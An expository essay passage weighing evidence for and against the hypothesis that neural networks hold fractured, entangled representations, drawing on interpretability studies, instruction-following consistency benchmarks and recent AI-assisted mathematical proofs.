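The early evidence for fracture came from GPT-3's answers to counting questions. In three trials of each, the model counted correctly when the question was about pencils and incorrectly when it was about chickens. Sheppard and colleagues take such results to suggest that GPT-3 had separate rules of thumb for different kinds of object rather than one way to count. But they infer this from six answers, which don't show what happened inside the model.

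This kind of test is also hard to repeat on newer models. Sheppard's team point out that once a failure becomes known, similar tasks end up in the training of the next generation. A model could then give the right answer by adding another rule of thumb. They think a large enough jumble of such rules could produce broad competence, so researchers have to look at the mechanisms inside the model.

In Othello, a player captures an opponent's pieces by trapping a line of them between two of their own, and this rule is the same everywhere on the board and in every direction. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two other researchers examined a small transformer that had learned to predict legal moves. They found many neurons that each apply a narrow rule to a few squares. For example, a neuron might mark certain squares as captured if a particular move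 has just happened and a neighbouring square is occupied. This fits the definition of fracture well, since the model uses many partial rules in place of one general rule.

Some of this duplication may be unavoidable, though. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a sequence, so it can reuse a rule from one move to the next. But when it works out the whole board at a single position in the sequence, it has no built-in way to apply one set of weights to all 64 squares. It may have to learn a separate version of the rule for each area of the board, whatever order its training games come in.

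In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found something similar in ordinary language models. Simple sums depended mostly on a small set of neurons. Each one responded to a pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fitted the pattern. No single neuron added the numbers, but together they usually gave the right answer the highest score. This mechanism was already the main source of the model's accuracy early in training, which suggests that further training refined a makeshift method instead of replacing it. That fits the argument from order, although nobody tested whether a different order would have led to a better method.

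Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the total, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, the only number ending in 5 is 95.

This is less tidy than the method children learn at school, but having two pathways doesn't make the model fractured. They do different jobs and the model needs both, like the five circles in the network that learned modular addition. The model would be fractured if it had one set of pathways for sums in a maths exercise and another for sums elsewhere. Lindsey's team found evidence against this, because the component that combines a 6 and a 9 was also active in very different settings, such as working out the year a journal volume appeared. So a language model can do arithmetic with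 a collection of heuristics and still use at least some of them across subjects.

### Counting along a curve

Other researchers have found representations that look well organised. In text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to predict where each line will end. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve in the space of its activations. Nearby counts have similar representations, so the curve works like a ruler. Attention heads twist this curve to compare the count with the line's width, which gives the space left for the next word. When the researchers altered these representations, the model's predictions changed as expected.

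In the same year, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that language models represent the days of the week in a circle and use that circle to answer questions such as what day is two days after Monday. Sheppard and colleagues cite these studies, and work on similar structures by Alexander Modell's and Usha Bhalla's teams, as evidence that language models have learned good representations of counting, weekdays, colour and other topics.

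The evidence is good for each topic separately, but fracture also concerns whether different topics share a mechanism. A model could have one tidy curve for counting characters in a line and another for counting chickens in a yard, which would still be the same fault as having separate mechanisms for bricks and apples. Researchers could check by moving the model's internal state along the character curve while it counts chickens. If its answer didn't change, it would probably be using a different mechanism to count them.

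Researchers' choice of topics to study may also make models look tidier than they are. Numbers, weekdays and colours have a known order, which gives researchers a shape to look for. It is harder to say what shape the concept of a promise should have, or how to recognise a fractured version of it.

Sheppard's team suggest that the amount of training data may explain the mixed evidence. Topics that the data cover well may approach a unified factored representation (UFR), while thinly covered ones remain fractured. This agrees with the finding that models tend to memorise until they have enough data. One could test the suggestion with two versions of the same concept, such as the seven-day week and the ten-day week of the French Revolutionary calendar, which appears in far less text. If the suggestion is right, a model might arrange the familiar days in a circle but handle the others as separate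 facts.

### How superposition differs from fracture

Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. This is easy to mistake for fracture. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. These directions can't all be at right angles, so the concepts interfere slightly.

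For example, a layer with two units can hold three concepts if their directions are 120° apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later unit reads out a concept by multiplying the layer's activity by that concept's direction, adding up the results and applying relu. If only the first concept is present, the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Relu turns the negative values into zero, which gives the correct readouts of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two concepts are both present, their readouts fall to 0.5 each. The method works well when concepts rarely occur together. If each concept appears independently in 1% of cases, any given pair appears together in only 0.01%.

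Each concept in this layer has one direction that every later unit can use, so the layer isn't fractured. It is mildly entangled, but this shows only when concepts occur together. By contrast, Network B, from the example of 2|x|, is fractured even though each of its two units has a single role that is easy to describe.

A network's representation can therefore be fractured or unified whether or not its individual neurons are interpretable. Sheppard and colleagues likewise say they don't assume polysemanticity goes together with a fractured entangled representation (FER).

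### Are neural networks already clean?

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had thought. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. He now thinks that he and others misread that evidence.

The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now believes that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. When he first studied this network, he found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture that kept the network's size and training data the same, 99–100%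 of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Its neurons can have positive or negative activations, and he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. By contrast, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure in a project he started at OpenAI in 2023. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one defines a single job.

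His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) gave more technical support in November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which presents neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. One of their experiments used a language model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, known as experts. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss by just 2.9%.

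inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this kind of test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9% limit, but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000.

A rising count might mean that larger models combine more overlapping heuristics for each prediction. It might equally mean that they draw on more distinct knowledge, since predicting text better requires keeping track of more. The count is consistent with both explanations because it doesn't measure whether any of the neurons duplicate each other's work.

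Other critics doubt the general claim. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

Even if Cammarata is right about every neuron, the question of fracture stays open. He found that when a network has little room, one neuron may cover cars in general, and that with more room it splits into neurons for many specific cars. These neurons all have clear jobs, but the network is unified only if they build on a shared representation of what cars have in common, and fractured if each has its own version. Labeling each neuron doesn't settle this, because it depends on how the neurons connect. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, raises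 a related doubt about whether even a large enough catalogue of interpretable features would completely describe a model.

The essay does contain some evidence that the training path shapes representations. Cammarata followed one neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. The neuron's final responses make sense only in light of its history, as does the doorknob connection that later controlled the size of a standing man. But this history seems harmless, because the neuron reused an early feature for something related, which is close to what Kumar's team hope an early regularity will allow.

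Neuron labels may also be least reliable on unfamiliar material, where fracture would matter most. A description that fits a neuron's activity on familiar text may not predict its activity elsewhere. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers wanted to understand models partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations.

### One request in ten versions

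Researchers can't inspect the internals of most leading models, so much of the recent evidence comes from the models' behaviour. If a model had one general way to follow an instruction, small changes to the wording should make little difference to how well it follows it.

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 541 requests whose requirements a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words. They made nine variants of each request. Three reworded it, three added a compatible instruction as a distraction, and three altered the task or a requirement, such as the word limit. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded on every version in a group.

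| Versions that GPT-5 had to get right | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The original | 95.9% |
| The original and three rewordings | 90.4% |
| The original and three altered tasks or requirements | 88.7% |
| The original and three with an added instruction | 86.5% |
| All ten | 78.4% |

The fall from 95.9% to 78.4% is a relative drop of 18.3%. Sheppard and colleagues cite this figure as evidence of FER and attribute it to "non-semantic changes", but only the rewordings preserve the meaning. Also requiring success on the rewordings produces a relative drop of about 5.7%.

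Part of any such drop comes from having more chances to fail. GPT-5 failed 4.1% of the original requests. A system that failed at that rate at random would get all ten versions right only about 66% of the time (0.959¹⁰ ≈ 0.66), and all four versions in a smaller group about 85% of the time. GPT-5 did better than this in every group. Its failures tended to cluster on the same requests, which suggests that some requests were hard for it in any wording.

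A pilot experiment by Dong and colleagues gives a stronger hint of fracture. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for texts of many different lengths. Changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many cases fail, although the looser limit should be easier to meet. A single mechanism for controlling length shouldn't be so sensitive. But a model that usually writes close to the limit can pass or fail by a few words, so this result can also be explained without fracture.

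Consistency is different from accuracy, however. Gemma 3's 27-billion-weight version came 17th among the open models on the original requests but rose to 7th when it had to get all ten versions right. Two models with similar scores can therefore differ in how evenly they apply their abilities. This could be because some models are more fractured than others, or because some trained on material closer to the original benchmark.

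### Easy questions, sixteen times

A newer benchmark, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), applies the same idea to the strongest models of late 2026. It has 136 families of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The best five of 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, these five models' average fell to 85.8%.

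Again, some decline was inevitable, since a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each try right would pass all 16 only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because the best models tend to get a given question either always right or always wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first, scored 97.8% on single tries and 97.5% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times out of four.

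Astra's scores imply that it consistently failed about 11 of the 544 questions, spread across about ten families. So it usually failed one question in a family and answered the other three correctly. If it had lacked the underlying skill altogether, it should have failed whole families. Kelly and colleagues also found that in the other leading models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family.

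This resembles GPT-3's trouble with pencils and chickens, since a skill seems to work in one case but not in a very similar one. But fractures may not be the cause, because different companies' models often fail the same question in a family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version got 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three together got 11 in 324. If each model had its own accidental fractures, different models should fail different versions. A shared failure suggests that something about that version's picture was hard to see, or that the models had the same gap in their training data.

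The types of error also suggest a problem with vision. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and in 40% of the failed cases the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A model can have one general way of counting and still miss a key that is half hidden behind another. Fracture would better explain the 8% of wrong answers in which a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and ignored a changed detail. In those cases, the model seems to have a separate way of answering the familiar version.

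Kelly's team found 42 cases in which a small model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. These cases suggest that the reasoning and the final answer can come from partly separate mechanisms, although a simple copying error would look the same.

These rates shouldn't be taken as typical of everyday use, because the authors kept only questions that had made at least one model fail. People are not perfectly consistent either. Individual volunteers working with pen and paper correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set.

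### Does inconsistency imply fracture?

The consistency of a network's behaviour is not enough to tell whether the network is fractured. A network with one counting mechanism will give varying answers if the mechanism is noisy or receives poor information from an image. Network B and the trained skull network are both fractured, yet they give the right output every time.

Models can also become more consistent without any change to their weights. With more time to reason, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon raised its score on families of mathematical and algorithmic questions from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision questions rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Dong and colleagues found that generating several answers and rejecting bad ones let a model with 4 billion weights overtake the most reliable open model in their study, which had 70 billion. Both methods give a model more chances to catch its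 mistakes without repairing its representations, so a model may score well even if those representations are still disordered.

A more direct test would teach a model something new about one version of a task and check whether its behaviour also changes on other versions. For example, researchers could train an open model to leave broken items out of its count, using only questions about pencils, and then ask it about chickens with broken eggs. If the model uses the same counting mechanism for both, it should leave out the broken eggs too. The test would need a control for reading comprehension, since a model could count well and still fail to infer that the convention was meant to apply beyond pencils.

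### The frontier of mathematics

Kumar and colleagues also expected FER to be most harmful at the "borderlands of human knowledge", because training data are sparse there. It would show up as "a clumsiness in grappling with novel material".

In September 2026, an AI system solved one of the best-known problems at that frontier. Mathematicians had wanted to know for roughly 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the system's proof that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can form a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. Quanta Magazine notes that this was one of six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, and that the result has been verified in Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a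 formal proof.

AI then helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. *Humanity's First Exam* cites the Lean proof that Levent Alpöge published on 20 November, which also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly.

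A critic of the hypothesis can reasonably say that its prediction failed. The systems couldn't have memorised the solutions, because nobody had written them down, and the work is hard to call clumsy. If today's models are full of FER, it evidently doesn't stop them from extending mathematics well beyond what people had achieved. A simpler explanation of the results is that performance and representation improve together with scale, as optimists expect.

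### Could search make up for fracture?

A defender can reply that these successes depended on an enormous amount of search. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, and they found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. They sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. A system with poor representations might succeed by making many bad attempts and a few good ones.

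Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, and each attempt at a step has a 1 in 10 chance of success. A system that has to get all 20 right in a single run would need about 10²⁰ runs on average. If it can recognise each correct step when it finds one, it needs only about 200 attempts in total. If fracture reduces the chance of success to 1 in 100, it needs about 2,000 attempts, which 10,000 agents could easily make. The finished proof would be the same in both cases, just as the two skull networks draw the same picture.

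But the example also shows the weakness of this defence. Adding agents makes a search feasible only if the system can recognise progress. A proof checker can confirm that a formal step is valid, but not that an unfinished strategy is promising. According to OpenAI, the work in Lean came after the agents had found their proof and took another 17 hours. During the search, the agents had to judge which ideas were worth pursuing, with some help from people who used OpenAI's coding tool to pass useful insights between groups. Because the mathematics was unfamiliar, that judgement is evidence of a fairly general grasp of the subject.

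The order of the work also helped. OpenAI gave its agents easier problems too, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler question in about 50 hours, and OpenAI then gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Those agents built the harder result on the easier one by reading the earlier proof, not by training on the two problems in sequence. An agent that can consult a written proof may depend less on how neatly its weights encode the idea.

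The defender can also question how unfamiliar these problems were. The answers were new, but people have written about mathematics for centuries, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. If Sheppard and colleagues are right that representations of well-covered topics come closer to UFR, models may represent the general principles of mathematics well and have applied them further. Parts of the approach also had human precedents. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that uses an outside force to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge used this method, with help from Anthropic's models, to prove a related result about the Euler equations. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, and that its own proofs differ significantly from it. The company considers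 it unlikely, but can't rule out, that data derived from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

This reply considerably narrows the original prediction. Kumar's team warned about the borderlands of knowledge in general, while the revised prediction applies only to borderlands whose basic principles are also poorly covered. The critic's objection to the broader prediction is right, at least for mathematics. The narrower one could still be true, but these proofs don't test it.

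### Learning from little, and learning without forgetting

Sheppard's team says neural networks still have difficulty with human-level sample efficiency, continual learning and creativity. The first two test the hypothesis better than famous problems do, because extensive search can't substitute for them as easily.

Sample efficiency is the ability to learn from few examples. A network that encodes a principle once should need fewer examples to apply it to a new case than a network that has to adjust several separate versions of it. Continual learning means adding knowledge over time without losing what was already learned. Lehman and Stanley's forthcoming report is about continual learning in Picbreeder networks, but nobody has compared it in more and less fractured language models.

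The Navier–Stokes search did not directly test either ability. OpenAI kept training its model during the project and gave the agents a newer version when it was ready, but the agents shared their discoveries through messages. OpenAI's account doesn't show how easily training could add the new method to the model's weights, or whether the model could then use the method in another branch of mathematics without being reminded of it.

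Poor performance on such tests wouldn't prove that fracture was the cause. A network may need many examples because gradient descent changes it only slightly with each one. New training can also overwrite old knowledge in a well-organised network if nothing protects the weights. A fair test therefore needs two models that differ in fracture but are otherwise as similar as possible.

The second network that scores regularity, which Sheppard's team call a unified factored organizer, might make this possible. Researchers could train two small language models on formal mathematics, one with the organizer's penalty and one without, until both proved the same share of ordinary theorems. They would then need to confirm that the penalty had reduced fracture, for instance by correcting a skill in one subject and measuring how much of the correction carried over to another. Next, they could teach both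 models an unfamiliar set of axioms from a few worked proofs and count how many examples and attempts each needed to prove new theorems. If the hypothesis is right, the less fractured model should need fewer examples and attempts, and should lose less of its earlier ability. If the two models did equally well, fracture would look much less important, even if it were common.
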